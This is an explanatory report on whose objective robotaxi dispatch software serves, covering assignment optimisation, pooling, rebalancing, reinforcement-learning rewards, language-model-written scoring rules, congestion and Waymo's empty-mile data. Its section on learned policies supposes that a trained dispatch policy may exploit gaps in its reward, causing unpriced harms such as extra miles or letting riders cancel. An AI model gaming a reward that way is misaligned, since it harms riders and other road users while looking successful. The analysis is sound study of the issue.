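# Whose objective a fleet dispatching AI should serve: the rider's or the city's

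## What a fleet dispatcher decides and who is affected

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Companies run robotaxis in fleets of hundreds or thousands. A fleet's dispatch system is the software that assigns cars to trips, chooses their routes, repositions them when empty and often sets the fare. Radio taxi firms had a person do this work. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft moved it into software but left the driving and many of the decisions to people. In a robotaxi fleet, one company, the operator, controls both the cars and the software. The dispatch objective is the quantity that the operator builds or trains the software to maximise or minimise, and it affects many people who don't use the service.

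Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, *What California regulators want from Waymo*, 2026). It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, so each car gives roughly 18 rides a day, and it plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). The service runs in 15 American cities (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. Company reports show 558,000 driverless miles in its best week up to late October, against a Waymo average of 3.90 million a week in the second quarter (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026). Apollo Go, the fleet of the Chinese search company Baidu, drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, or some 1.6 million miles a week, and is present in 30 cities,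 some of which have only tests so far (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026). Growth has been fast. Passengers in California's driverless taxis covered less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024 (Our World in Data, *Track driverless taxi usage in California*). In September 2026, Waymo's busiest month in the state, it completed 1,528,823 rides there, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

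### One booking

Suppose a traveller in San Antonio, Texas, wants to get to the airport. Since 14 October 2026, anyone in the city can hail a driverless car for that trip, as Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced. The steps that follow are common to ride-hailing in general.

When a traveller types in a destination, the dispatch system estimates how long a car would take to arrive and how long the trip would last, then returns a quote with a price and a waiting time. Some people decline the quote and take a bus, drive themselves or stay at home, so it already affects who travels by robotaxi.

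If the traveller accepts, the system must find a car. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Li, Alharbi and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version of this problem as matching waiting riders with available cars. Each possible pair is given a number, such as the rider's wait in minutes, and the software looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total. Suppose one car is two minutes from Ana and three from Ben, while another is four minutes from Ana and twelve from Ben. If Ana gets her nearest car, Ben waits twelve minutes and the total is fourteen. If the cars swap, the total falls to seven, but Ana waits two minutes longer and will probably never know it. The number could also measure dollars or miles, which would change the answer.

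The car then drives empty to the pickup, collects the traveller and heads for the airport, perhaps stopping for a second rider on the way. Once the traveller gets out, the system may send the empty car to a new pickup, a charger, a parking space, or a place across town where requests are expected. The traveller's booking is over, but the car is still sharing the road with other drivers.

### Five decisions

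Li and colleagues name matching, rebalancing, routing, charging and pooling as the tasks of running a robotaxi fleet. This report counts charging as part of rebalancing, since both concern what an empty car does next, and adds the fare. The five decisions are then price, assignment (matching), pooling, route and rebalancing.

Price affects more people than any other dispatch decision. A higher fare at a busy hour earns the operator more per trip and shortens the wait for riders who can pay it by pricing out those who can't. A low fare helps riders but may harm nearly everyone else on the street, depending on how those riders would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi trip that replaces a drive in a private car changes traffic little, but one that replaces a bus ride adds a car to the road and takes a fare from the bus company. If enough passengers leave, the bus may run less often for the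 people who still depend on it.

Assignment mostly shifts waiting time from one rider to another, as it did between Ana and Ben. It also affects other road users, because a car sent from further away drives more empty miles to reach the pickup. An operator can use assignment to favour the more lucrative request, which leaves the rider with the short, cheap trip waiting.

With pooling, riders who booked separately share a vehicle for part of the way. Each usually pays less but has some detour delay, the extra travel time that sharing causes. The operator collects two fares with one car. Li and colleagues credit pooling with smaller fleets, lower energy use and less congestion, which would make other road users and residents the main beneficiaries. These benefits arise only if the riders would otherwise have taken separate cars. When vehicles take four or more passengers, there are so many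 possible combinations of riders that researchers resort to simplifications, such as serving requests in order of arrival, which also affect who waits.

Of a dispatcher's decisions, the route is the easiest for a rider to see. A rider wants the quickest road, but an operator with many cars in the same streets can coordinate them in ways no single driver can. Li and colleagues point to the potential for spreading a fleet over alternative roads, or staggering its cars in time, so that they don't all meet at the same bottleneck. Some riders would then arrive a little later so that traffic as a whole moved faster. Residents also care about these choices, since the cars may be sent down their streets.

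The best road is sometimes closed to robotaxis. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) relays one rider's account of a short trip that took over an hour because the car could not use highways. This is a single anecdote, but the constraint behind it is now common. Nusca reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into an active construction closure, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. An earlier pause gives some idea of how such a limit affects ridership. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and brought them back gradually from late July. Hubbard calculates that its Californian rides ran at about 315,000 a week in June, fell to about 288,000 in July and August, and rose to 357,000 in September. The timing is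 consistent with an effect from the freeway pause, but the regulator also approved a much larger service area in mid-August, which may explain part of the recovery.

Rebalancing means moving empty cars to where the operator expects or wants to serve trips, and it mainly benefits people who have not booked yet. Li and colleagues say that it raises the share of requests a fleet can serve and can cut waiting times, most of all when cars are scarce. The operator earns more from the same fleet. But the empty driving burdens other traffic and the streets where the cars pass or wait. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Rebalancing also means a longer wait for the next rider in a district that the cars have left. The operator bears part of the expense of empty driving. Waymo's remote staff had to help its cars about 4.9 times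 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, although far more of the driving was empty in the third, so an empty mile seems to need about as much help as a full one. The operator therefore has a reason to avoid wasted miles, but this expense gives it no reason to consider the delay to other road users, such as a bus stuck behind an empty car.

### Central control and driver choice

*Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here*, a guide for local governments from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) in North America, describes robotaxis as operating much like ride-hail companies "without the driver". Removing the driver changes dispatch more than that phrase suggests, though riders still order a car by phone in the same way.

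A typical ride-hail driver decides whether to work tonight, where to wait between trips and whether to accept the trip on offer. The company can influence these choices with bonuses, higher fares at busy times or a map of where demand is strong, but the drivers still make them. If the company wants cars in a quiet suburb at eleven at night, it has to give drivers a reason to go there. Drivers turn down long pickups, go home when they are tired and gather near airports because they have heard that the fares are good. Where the cars go therefore depends on both the software's dispatch objective and thousands of individual decisions by drivers.

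A robotaxi goes where the software sends it, which could help a city a great deal. A rule that ten cars must always be within reach of a given district is hard to impose on independent drivers but technically easy for a robotaxi fleet to follow. The fleet can follow any other objective just as easily. If it is more profitable to leave that district without cars, the software can send them all elsewhere, whereas a human driver who lives there might still wait nearby for a fare.

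The difference also matters for reading the evidence, much of which comes from human-driven services. When a study finds that ride-hail cars cruise empty or avoid certain neighbourhoods, part of the cause may be the drivers' habits, and a robotaxi fleet might do better or worse. In many human-driven services, the driver also bears much of the cost of unpaid waiting, while a robotaxi operator has its own capital tied up in idle cars. That operator may keep fewer spare cars than a platform whose drivers bear the cost of waiting, or it may send its cars to look for trips more aggressively, and general reasoning doesn't settle which.

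Calculating the best action for every car centrally gets harder as the fleet grows. Li and colleagues note that designers can split the calculation among many smaller programs, with some loss of quality. The programs still share one central objective. Control can also be split between companies. In Austin and Atlanta, riders get Waymo's cars through Uber, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, a German blog post that relays estimates from Bloomberg. This arrangement makes it less obvious which company decides what.

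### Three aims

A fleet dispatcher's designers must decide whose costs and benefits its objective should count, and how much weight to give each. The rider wants a fast, cheap trip. The city here means the public authority acting for everyone the fleet affects, including riders. It has to weigh both the rider's time and money and the trip's external costs, which fall on people other than the rider and the operator. The operator, which writes the software, wants profit.

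It is tempting to fold the operator into one of the other two, usually the rider's side, on the grounds that a company lives by pleasing its customers. A small invented case shows why this doesn't work. At rush hour a rider at a railway station asks for a three-mile trip that takes twelve minutes. The operator could send any of three cars:

- The near car is half a mile and two minutes away.
- The far car is two miles and ten minutes away.
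- The shared car is five minutes away with a passenger already aboard. Pooling adds six minutes to the new rider's trip and only one mile to the car's route.

Each mile costs the operator one dollar. The operator also expects someone beside the near car to request an airport trip within minutes, which would earn it $40 after costs. That person will use a rival's app unless one of the operator's cars is close by, so the airport trip adds the same traffic whichever company provides it.

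| Car sent | Rider's time to destination | Rider's fare | Miles added to the road | Operator's profit, airport trip included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | 14 minutes | $18 | 3.5 | $14.50 (airport trip lost) |
| Far car | 22 minutes | $18 | 5 | $53 |
| Shared car | 23 minutes | $12 | 1 | $51 |

A rider in a hurry wants the near car. A city that puts a high value on road space at rush hour prefers the shared car, even after counting the time that both passengers lose. The operator earns most by sending the far car, which is eight minutes slower for the rider than the near one and adds more traffic than either alternative. The public therefore gains nothing from the rider's longer wait, though someone who saw the choice only as rider against city might assume that it did.

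The shared car could easily have been the more profitable choice. It would be if the rider would cancel rather than wait ten minutes, because the far car would then earn nothing from this trip. It would also be if the city charged more than 50 cents for each mile added to the road. The operator's aim can match the rider's or the city's, but only where displeasing them costs the operator money.

How a company pursues profit also depends on how soon it wants it. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Hong reports, and Waymo itself raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. A company at this stage may well offer low fares and short waits to win riders, and for a while its objective can look much like theirs. Or it may drive miles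 in markets it has not opened yet. Waymo's Californian miles without an assigned ride grew by half in a single quarter. Hubbard lists preparing new territory among the possible reasons, along with a fleet that outgrew demand and a patchy return to the freeways, and the regulator's data do not show which it was. If expansion was the reason, those miles served neither that day's riders nor any aim of the city's.

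NACTO says that under current rules, city officials have few tools, if any, for guiding robotaxi operations towards public goals, and rarely have the data to see how the cars affect congestion. An operator has little reason to design its software to reduce the problems its fleet causes for others unless it faces a law, a charge or the threat of losing customers over them.

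## How an objective enters the dispatch software

Dispatch software represents an operator's objective as numbers in several parts of the program. Most of what is publicly known about these numbers comes from research controllers that universities and company laboratories run in simulation, often on New York taxi records. Some of these studies describe human-driven ride-hailing, but their simulated drivers accept every trip the program assigns, so they behave much like robotaxis.

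### One dispatch cycle

The simplest dispatch system assigns each rider a car as soon as the request arrives. *Timing the Match* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares this with batching, which platforms such as Uber use. In batching, the software collects requests for a fixed interval and then matches them all at once. A longer interval gives the software more rider-car pairs to choose from, but riders wait longer to hear which car is coming.

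Next the software lists the possible matches between cars and riders. A car can serve a request only if it has enough free seats and can arrive before the rider gives up. In a pooled fleet the list also has to include groups of riders, and a hundred requests contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The software scores each combination of car and riders, chooses among them as it did for Ana and Ben, and sends the cars. Riders who get no car wait for the next cycle or cancel. Finally, the software decides where the idle cars should go.

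Many later pooling systems build on the algorithm in *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment* (Alonso-Mora, Samaranayake and colleagues, 2017). It lists the groups of requests that one vehicle could carry, links each group to the vehicles able to carry it, and gives every link a score. It then searches for the set of links with the lowest total score that assigns each vehicle at most one group and each rider at most one vehicle. The search starts from a quick, greedy allocation and improves it until time runs out, so the system has a usable answer whenever the cycle ends. Finally, it sends spare vehicles towards demand.

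In tests on New York taxi data, 2,000 ten-seat vehicles (15% of the taxi fleet) or 3,000 four-seat vehicles could serve 98% of demand, with a mean wait of 2.8 minutes and a mean delay of 3.5 minutes. These headline figures cover fleet size and riders' time, but not how many miles the vehicles would drive.

### The assignment problem

Choosing among the combinations is an optimisation problem. For a pooled fleet it can take this form:

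Minimise Σ c(v,g)·x(v,g) + K·Σ z(r)

subject to these conditions:

- For every vehicle v, the sum of x(v,g) over all groups g is at most 1.
- For every request r, the sum of x(v,g) over all vehicles and all groups that contain r, plus z(r), equals 1.
- Every x and every z is either 0 or 1.

The symbols mean the following:

- v is a vehicle, r is a waiting request, and g is a group of one or more requests that the vehicle can feasibly carry.
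- x(v,g) is 1 if the system sends vehicle v to serve group g, and 0 if it doesn't.
- c(v,g) is the cost that the operator's scoring formula gives to that choice.
- z(r) is 1 if request r gets no car in this cycle, and 0 if it does.
- K is the penalty for each request that gets no car.

If every group has one rider, this becomes Ana and Ben's problem. Li and colleagues write that version as maximising the total profit from the matches, and the Hungarian method, a procedure from the 1950s, solves it exactly. The conditions don't determine what c should measure, so the same solver works as well on minutes as on dollars or grams of carbon dioxide.

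The choice of the penalty K also reflects an aim, though K looks like a technical setting. Suppose serving a distant rider would cost $9 by the operator's formula, and K is $6. The cheapest solution then leaves the rider without a car in every cycle until the rider cancels or a car comes closer. If the operator raises K to $10, the software sends an idle car at once.

### Two riders and three objectives

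An invented case shows how much depends on c. Two riders leave the same station for addresses in the same part of town. The operator can send each rider a separate car or put both in one. Driving costs $0.60 a mile, and each minute of rider delay counts as $0.40.

| Plan | Miles driven | Fares | Driving cost | Total rider delay | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two solo cars | 12 | $30 | $7.20 | none | $22.80 |
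| One pooled car | 7.5 | $22 | $4.50 | 10 minutes | $17.50 |

The software sends two cars whether c measures rider delay or lost profit. In the case of lost profit, it does so because pooling saves $2.70 in driving but gives up $8 in fares.

Social cost is the sum of driving costs, delay costs and the external cost of each mile. It excludes fares because both riders travel either way, so fares only move money from them to the operator. With an external cost of e dollars a mile, the solo plan costs 7.20 + 12e and the pooled plan costs 4.50 + 4.00 + 7.5e. Pooling is cheaper once e exceeds 1.30 ÷ 4.5, or about $0.29 a mile. At $0.50 a mile, the solo plan costs society $13.20 and the pooled plan $12.25.

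Minimizing delay and maximizing profit lead to the same choice here, but for different reasons, and minimizing delay doesn't quite serve the riders' interest either. Pooling adds ten minutes to the two riders' trips, worth $4, and saves them $8 in fares. If they could see both prices and valued their time at that rate, they would choose to share, and only the operator would lose.

### Weights, limits and forecasts

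In practice c is often a weighted sum. *Hierarchical Optimization via LLM-Guided Objective Evolution for Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical handmade version, with one weight each for distance, time and the use of the fleet. The weights convert miles and minutes into a common unit, as the $0.40 a minute did above, and a quantity with a weight of zero has no effect on c.

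What the formula counts can greatly change how long passengers wait. In one simulated scenario on Chicago taxi data, with heavy and lopsided demand, passengers waited 145 minutes on average when the formula counted only distance, and 21 minutes when it also counted time and fleet use. The likely reason is that a distance-only formula doesn't penalize giving one well-placed taxi a long queue of passengers while other taxis stand idle.

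An operator could include external cost by the same method, but a small weight may not change the dispatch. Pooling the two riders from the station lowers profit by $5.30 and saves 4.5 miles. With a charge of $0.50 a mile added to the profit formula, the software would still send two cars, even though pooling has the lower social cost at that value. It would pool the riders only if the charge exceeded about $1.18 a mile.

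Hard limits remove options before the software scores anything. Suppose the ten minutes of delay fall unevenly, seven on one rider and three on the other. A rule that no rider may lose more than five minutes excludes the pooled plan, however high the external cost of the other plans. The rule protects riders from long delays, but delays of up to five minutes don't affect the choice unless the score also counts them.

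Constraints can also express public aims. Li and colleagues describe a rebalancing model that minimises the time cars spend moving empty while requiring the same service rate at every station. That requirement sends cars to quiet stations, so anyone who looked only at what the model minimises would mistake it for a cost-cutting program.

The demand forecast matters most for idle cars. In Li and colleagues' version for a profit-seeking operator, the software maximises the profit from passenger trips minus the cost of empty moves, and it can't plan for more trips between two places than are forecast. It therefore sends few cars to a district with a low forecast, whatever the objective.

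Demand forecasts usually come from records of past trips, and Li and colleagues warn that these records depend on past supply. If a hundred people in a district want a car on a typical evening but only forty can get one, the records show forty trips, the forecast predicts forty, and the software sends enough cars for forty. Statisticians can correct for this unrecorded demand, but an operator has to decide to do so, and a better forecast may mean sending cars to places where they earn less.

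A forecast can also change an assignment, even when the operator's aim stays the same. Pooling the two riders leaves the second car free. If the software predicts that this car will earn $6 after costs in the meantime, on a trip the operator would otherwise lose, the pooled plan yields $23.50, compared with $22.80 from two solo cars.

Another problem is that idle cars may all head for the same busy spot. *RideSkill* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) assigns them one at a time in random order and lowers a region's remaining demand each time it sends a car there. In simulations of Manhattan, this step raised the service rate from 88% to 92%, averaged over twelve hours of the day. The published measures don't include the empty miles this required.

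### Learned policies and missing costs

Reinforcement learning replaces some of these handmade formulas with practice in a simulator. At each step t, the software observes the state s (where the cars and riders are), takes an action a, and receives a number, the reward R. Training adjusts the policy, which is the rule that turns states into actions, so as to maximise

E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) ]

Here E is the average over chance outcomes, the sum runs over all steps in the simulated period, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The discount is also part of the objective. At 0.99 per minute, a dollar received an hour from now counts as about 55 cents, so the policy gains less from placing cars for the evening rush.

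Many ride-hailing systems keep the assignment step and learn only the scores, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their survey of earlier work. The learned score replaces c(v,g), so an engineer can no longer read the weights from a formula and has to look at the reward instead.

Bao and colleagues trained a policy with a simple choice: match the waiting riders now or keep collecting requests. For pooled rides, its reward is

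R = −(φ·M + τ·D + W)

where M is the time riders spend waiting for a match, W is the time they then wait for the car, and D is their detour delay. The weights φ and τ reflect how much riders mind each kind of delay. The policy outperformed fixed intervals in simulation, with shorter waits and detour delays. Vehicle miles, energy and delay to other traffic appear nowhere in its reward.

Training compares actions only by the rewards that follow them. Suppose the reward counts riders' time but not miles driven, and two plans take the same number of rider minutes, one with 12 miles of driving and the other with 7.5. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer the shorter plan. If the longer plan saves a single minute, the policy learns to prefer it. In general, when the reward leaves out a harm, the policy learns to cause more of it wherever that slightly improves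 what the reward counts.

Leaving a cost out of the objective does less harm when that cost rises and falls with the ones that remain. Sending a nearer car reduces both waiting time and empty miles, so a policy with no information about miles will still avoid many empty ones. Pooling is harder to handle without that information, because it usually saves miles but takes more of riders' time.

The same reward also has no separate penalty for losing passengers, who cancel in the simulation if they have no match after five minutes. A rider who gives up can therefore lower the reward by less than one who waits ten minutes for a distant car. It is unclear whether the trained policy ever exploited this, but an operator that copied the reward would want to check.

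Some terms in a reward, on the other hand, add no goal, so a reward with many terms may have fewer goals than it seems to. Bao and colleagues trained a policy that got useful feedback about pickups and detours only when it made a match, which slows learning. They therefore added a term to the reward at every step, equal to the change in an estimate of how good a match would be at that moment. Over the whole simulation these changes cancel, because each estimate is added once and subtracted once, and a correction at the last step removes the remainder. The total reward and the best policy therefore stay the same.

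A simulator can also leave out a harm the fleet causes, such as congestion. In Bao and colleagues' simulator, cars always travel at 40 kilometres an hour, however many are on the road. Li and colleagues report that most studies likewise treat congestion as something the fleet can't affect, which is reasonable for a small fleet but wrong for a large one. Adding traffic delay to the reward would achieve nothing in such a simulator, because every action would produce the same delay.

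The most common remedy in this field is a US Bureau of Public Roads formula in which travel time rises with the fourth power of traffic. A road at capacity takes 15% longer to drive than an empty one, and a road 20% above capacity takes 31% longer. A policy needs some such link between the fleet and the traffic to learn that its own cars slow everyone down.

Operators can even train a policy without writing a reward. In imitation learning, which Li and colleagues also cover, the software learns to copy decisions made by an optimiser or an older set of rules. It also inherits the aims behind those decisions. If the old system did not account for bus delays, a faithful copy won't either, and its developers may never have discussed the omission.

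### Objectives written by language models

Some recent systems use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write the scoring formulas. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model receives the positions of taxis and passengers at every decision step and writes a new formula for matching them. A conventional solver applies the formula and keeps the result within the limits. Between simulation runs, a search procedure feeds the more successful formulas back to the model to improve.

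Average waits were about 16% shorter than with the best rival methods on New York and Chicago taxi data. In one case with 130 passengers and 80 taxis, the average wait was 2.2 minutes when the model rewrote the formula at every step, and 4.6 minutes when it wrote the formula only once.

In this arrangement, the objective comes from outside the language model. The model is instructed to reduce waiting, and the search ranks its formulas by mean wait. A formula that includes distance or fleet use may have been kept only because it saved passengers time, so the ranking measure, rather than the formula's terms, shows the system's objective.

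The software may not be using the formula on file. The solver rejected some of the model's formulas as invalid, and the software then used a default instead. In the 130-passenger case, 36.7% of the formulas failed when the instructions lacked strict rules about format. With the barest instructions, average waits were identical in every run because the software was using the default formula.

Zhao and colleagues gave the language model more freedom. Before deployment, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write a set of scoring rules, each with a stated objective and its own measure of success. The model also wrote a program that blends the rules for each car according to the operator's objective. No language model runs while the fleet is operating, which keeps dispatch fast.

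The measure of success could use only quantities from a list that the researchers supplied. The list covered revenue, requests served, service time, detours and drivers' income, but not total vehicle miles, traffic or emissions, so the model could not score its rules on those. The blending program can respond to a price on empty moves, but it can use only the rules it is given.

After each search, the model checks a rule's measured behaviour against its stated purpose. If the behaviour is coherent but the description is wrong, the model rewrites the description. If the measure of success rewards the wrong behaviour, the model writes a new measure and starts the search again. This catches mismatches between a rule's description and its behaviour, which are a real risk when a program writes its own goals, but it doesn't test whether the purpose was good.

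A manager can also change the finished system's objective with one sentence in plain language, which may not mention the people who will wait longer as a result. When Zhao and colleagues asked the system to favour long trips, which tend to bring in more revenue, the mean wait rose from 1.66 to 3.37 minutes, detour delay rose from 0.30 to 1.75 minutes, and the share of requests completed fell from 82% to 72%. When they asked it to reduce detours, detour delay fell to 0.16 minutes and the mean wait rose to 2.07 minutes, though waits varied a good deal between test periods.

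### How far published controllers can be compared

Li and colleagues' review of research practice suggests that a city can't look up which controller serves the public best. Many papers come without code, and many simulators are private or poorly documented. Papers often don't report the fleet size, how they divide a city into regions, or that they removed streets from the map to speed up the computing. The word "dispatching" means matching in some papers and rebalancing in others. New York's public trip records give researchers a common test, but a Shenzhen dataset used in many studies is no longer on the website of DiDi, the ride-hailing company that released it. The review is qualitative, so it doesn't count how many controllers fail when someone tries to rebuild them.

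Implementations of a well-known method can differ. The transport simulator described in Argonne National Laboratory's *Alonso-Mora et al. DRS Matching Strategy* includes the Alonso-Mora algorithm's assignment step but not yet its repositioning of idle vehicles. Two teams that each report beating "Alonso-Mora" could therefore have tested against different versions of the algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues' language-model method beat its rivals in their own tests. When Zhao and colleagues, who built the other language-model system, ran the method in their simulator, its mean wait over the hours of the day was more than 1.8 minutes, compared with 1.72 for simply sending the nearest car. Both results may be right, since the method was designed for solo rides and the second simulator pools them. Outsiders can't rerun the comparison because Zhao and colleagues, citing company policy, haven't published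 their code, though Zhang and colleagues have published theirs.

Fleet size can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Zhao and colleagues tested seven fleets of 200 to 1,500 cars. Sending the nearest car served 63% of requests on average and the RideSkill algorithm served 66%, but the standard deviation across fleet sizes was 24 percentage points for each method.

Molkenthin, Schröder and Timme (2019), in *Topological universality of on-demand ride-sharing efficiency*, propose a measure of load that makes such tests easier to compare. The load is the number of requests an hour times the average trip length, divided by the number of vehicles times their speed. Above 1, the fleet can't serve everyone without pooling. With 6,000 requests an hour, four-kilometre trips and 1,000 cars at 30 kilometres an hour, the load is 0.8. With 700 cars, it is 1.14. An algorithm that seems to serve riders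 well at the lower load may have to make them share, or turn them away, at the higher one.

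## Traffic, emissions and empty miles

Every car on a busy road slows the others. The marginal external cost of a car is the cost that adding it imposes on other people, and in heavy traffic much of that cost is delay.

### One road

Suppose a road takes 10 + x/100 minutes to drive, where x is the number of vehicles that use it in an hour. With 1,000 vehicles an hour, the trip takes 20 minutes. One more vehicle lengthens everybody's trip by a hundredth of a minute, or 0.6 seconds. That is too little for any driver to notice, but together the thousand drivers lose ten minutes. The extra trip therefore adds 30 minutes of total driving time, 20 for the person who makes it and 10 for everyone else.

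If T(x) is the travel time with x vehicles on the road, and T′(x) is the amount by which one more vehicle raises it, then a trip adds T(x) + x·T′(x) to everyone's total travel time. A lone driver deciding whether to take the road counts only T(x). An operator with n of the x vehicles counts T(x) + n·T′(x), because its cars also delay one another. For a fleet with a fifth of the traffic, that comes to 22 minutes.

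| Share of the traffic | Minutes counted per trip | Minutes ignored per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A lone driver | 20 | 10 |
| One fifth | 22 | 8 |
| One half | 25 | 5 |
| All of it | 30 | 0 |

A larger fleet bears more of the congestion that each of its trips causes, but the total delay it causes outsiders can still grow. The smaller fleet's 200 cars add two minutes to the trips of 800 other drivers, or 1,600 minutes an hour. A fleet of 500 adds five minutes to the trips of 500 others, or 2,500 minutes an hour. The total starts to fall once the fleet makes up more than half the cars on the road, because there are fewer outsiders to delay.

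An empty car takes up as much road as a full one. Sending it down this road uses some electricity, adds some wear and delays the operator's other cars by a total of two minutes. The operator accounts for these effects but not for the eight minutes that other drivers lose.

### Two roads

If a second road to the same destination always takes 21 minutes, all 1,000 drivers will stay on the first road, which takes them 20. This is a user equilibrium, a pattern of traffic in which no driver can shorten a trip by switching. The system optimum, the pattern with the lowest total travel time, would put 450 cars on the second road and cut the total from 20,000 minutes to 17,975.

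A fleet that controls 200 of the cars can move some of them over. How many it moves depends on whose time its dispatch objective includes.

| What the fleet minimises | Fleet cars on the second road | Fleet's total minutes | Other drivers' total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car's own trip | 0 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| The fleet's travel time | 50 | 3,975 | 15,600 |
| Everyone's travel time | 200 | 4,200 | 14,400 |

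The selfish fleet moves only 50 of its 200 cars, which saves its own riders 25 minutes in total and other drivers 400. Moving a 51st car would delay its riders more than it helped them. A fleet that served the whole city would move all 200 cars. Its own riders would each arrive a minute later, and everyone else would arrive two minutes earlier.

Engineers call this balanced routing. Staggered routing instead delays some departures briefly. Coppola, Hiermann and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Balanced and Staggered Routing in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, tested the two methods together on a simulated map of lower Manhattan with 302 junctions. They built 31 test cases from 2009 New York taxi records, each with about 6,000 trips, and compressed a full day's trips into one hour to create realistic congestion. Each trip had up to five possible routes, and the software could delay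 its start by at most 20% of the trip's travel time on empty roads. In the baseline, every driver left on time and took whichever route looked fastest at that moment.

With the software in control of every car, balancing alone cut total delay by a median of 12% and staggering alone by 13%. Together they cut it by about 23%, nearly the sum of the two. Most late starts were late by less than 40 seconds, and most of the trips that took longer did so by less than 15 seconds.

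The savings were also small. Delay, defined here as time beyond the fastest trip on empty roads, made up only 12% of travel time in the baseline, so a 23% cut in delay shortens total travel time by a little under 3%. The software saved 10 to 17 hours over some 6,000 trips, or six to ten seconds per trip. Coppola and colleagues say their test cases may understate real congestion, and the gain could be larger on more crowded streets.

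For one of the 31 days, the researchers also let the software control only part of the traffic. One version minimised everyone's travel time. The other minimised only the fleet's, which they call the profit-oriented case, although it doesn't include fares. Both versions reduced delay for the fleet and for other traffic, whatever share of the cars the software controlled, but other drivers' delays stayed relatively high under the fleet-only version. Controlling a tenth of the cars achieved a quarter of the largest possible reduction in delay, and controlling half achieved three quarters. These figures seem to describe the version that minimised everyone's travel time, because the fleet-only version's results improved roughly linearly with the share of cars controlled.

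This is good news for a city that can't choose the operator's objective, but the result has some large limitations. The software was given every trip in advance and had up to four hours to plan one hour of traffic. The other drivers didn't react to the emptier streets, whereas real drivers might drive more. The number of trips was also the same with and without the fleet, so the result concerns how well a fleet uses the roads once its cars are on them. A fleet that adds many miles could easily cancel a 3% gain.

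### Waymo's miles in California

The best public record of those added miles comes from California, where the state regulator requires robotaxi companies to report every quarter. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed Waymo's reports from August 2023, when it began full commercial service in San Francisco, to December 2025. In that time Waymo completed 13.8 million trips, carried 19.3 million passengers and drove 86.3 million miles. All three grew by about 15% a month on average.

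The reports divide the miles into those driven without an assigned ride, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger. Only 53.6% of the miles were driven with a passenger, which leaves about 40 million empty miles.

Whether the service became more efficient depends on the measure. Empty miles per trip fell 45%, from about 5.1 in the first month to 2.8 at the end of 2025. The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36% at the start, but from mid-2025 it stayed at 55% to 57%. Passengers' trips were getting longer in those later months, probably because Waymo had expanded into the suburbs and onto freeways. Other things being equal, longer trips should have raised the share. It didn't rise, so empty miles per trip had presumably stopped falling.

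Of the two kinds of empty mile, driving to pickups took up a slowly shrinking part of the total, while driving without an assigned ride went up and down with no clear trend. Abdelhalim attributes the decline in driving to pickups to more cars and more riders, spread more evenly. The average gap between one trip and the next was about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with 28.6 minutes over the whole period.

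The share of Waymo's miles driven with no rider rose from 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026, slightly below the earlier plateau, to 47.9% in the third, according to Hubbard. Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. By these figures, empty miles per ride rose from about 2.8 to 3.9, reversing about half of the improvement since 2023. The increase may not last, particularly since the quarter included a freeway pause, but it shows that the share of empty miles can rise above the earlier plateau.

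The average trip carried 1.4 passengers throughout the period Abdelhalim studied. He takes this as a sign that riders are reluctant to share rides, and cites Bruce Schaller's *Can Sharing a Ride Make for Less Traffic?* (2021) for the view that driverless cars are unlikely to change that. The figure is weak evidence of reluctance, because a couple going out to dinner counts the same as two strangers sharing a ride.

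The published filings are heavily redacted and give monthly totals for the whole state. They don't distinguish an empty mile at four in the morning from one in downtown San Francisco at five in the afternoon, which delays far more people. They also contain no data on traffic speeds or on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. Nobody can tell from them whether Waymo has slowed traffic or by how much.

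They do allow a comparison with human-driven ride-hailing, where Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40% of miles are empty. The transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog California (2026) that industry insiders had assured him robotaxis would cut empty driving to very low levels. So far, robotaxis drive roughly the same share of their miles empty as human-driven ride-hailing does.

### Ride-hailing and traffic speeds

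To find out whether a fleet slows traffic, researchers need to estimate what traffic would have been without it. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) did this for human-driven ride-hailing in San Francisco, combining measured travel times with data collected from the interfaces of two ride-hailing companies. Weekday vehicle hours of delay rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, but the model estimated that they would have risen by 22% without ride-hailing.

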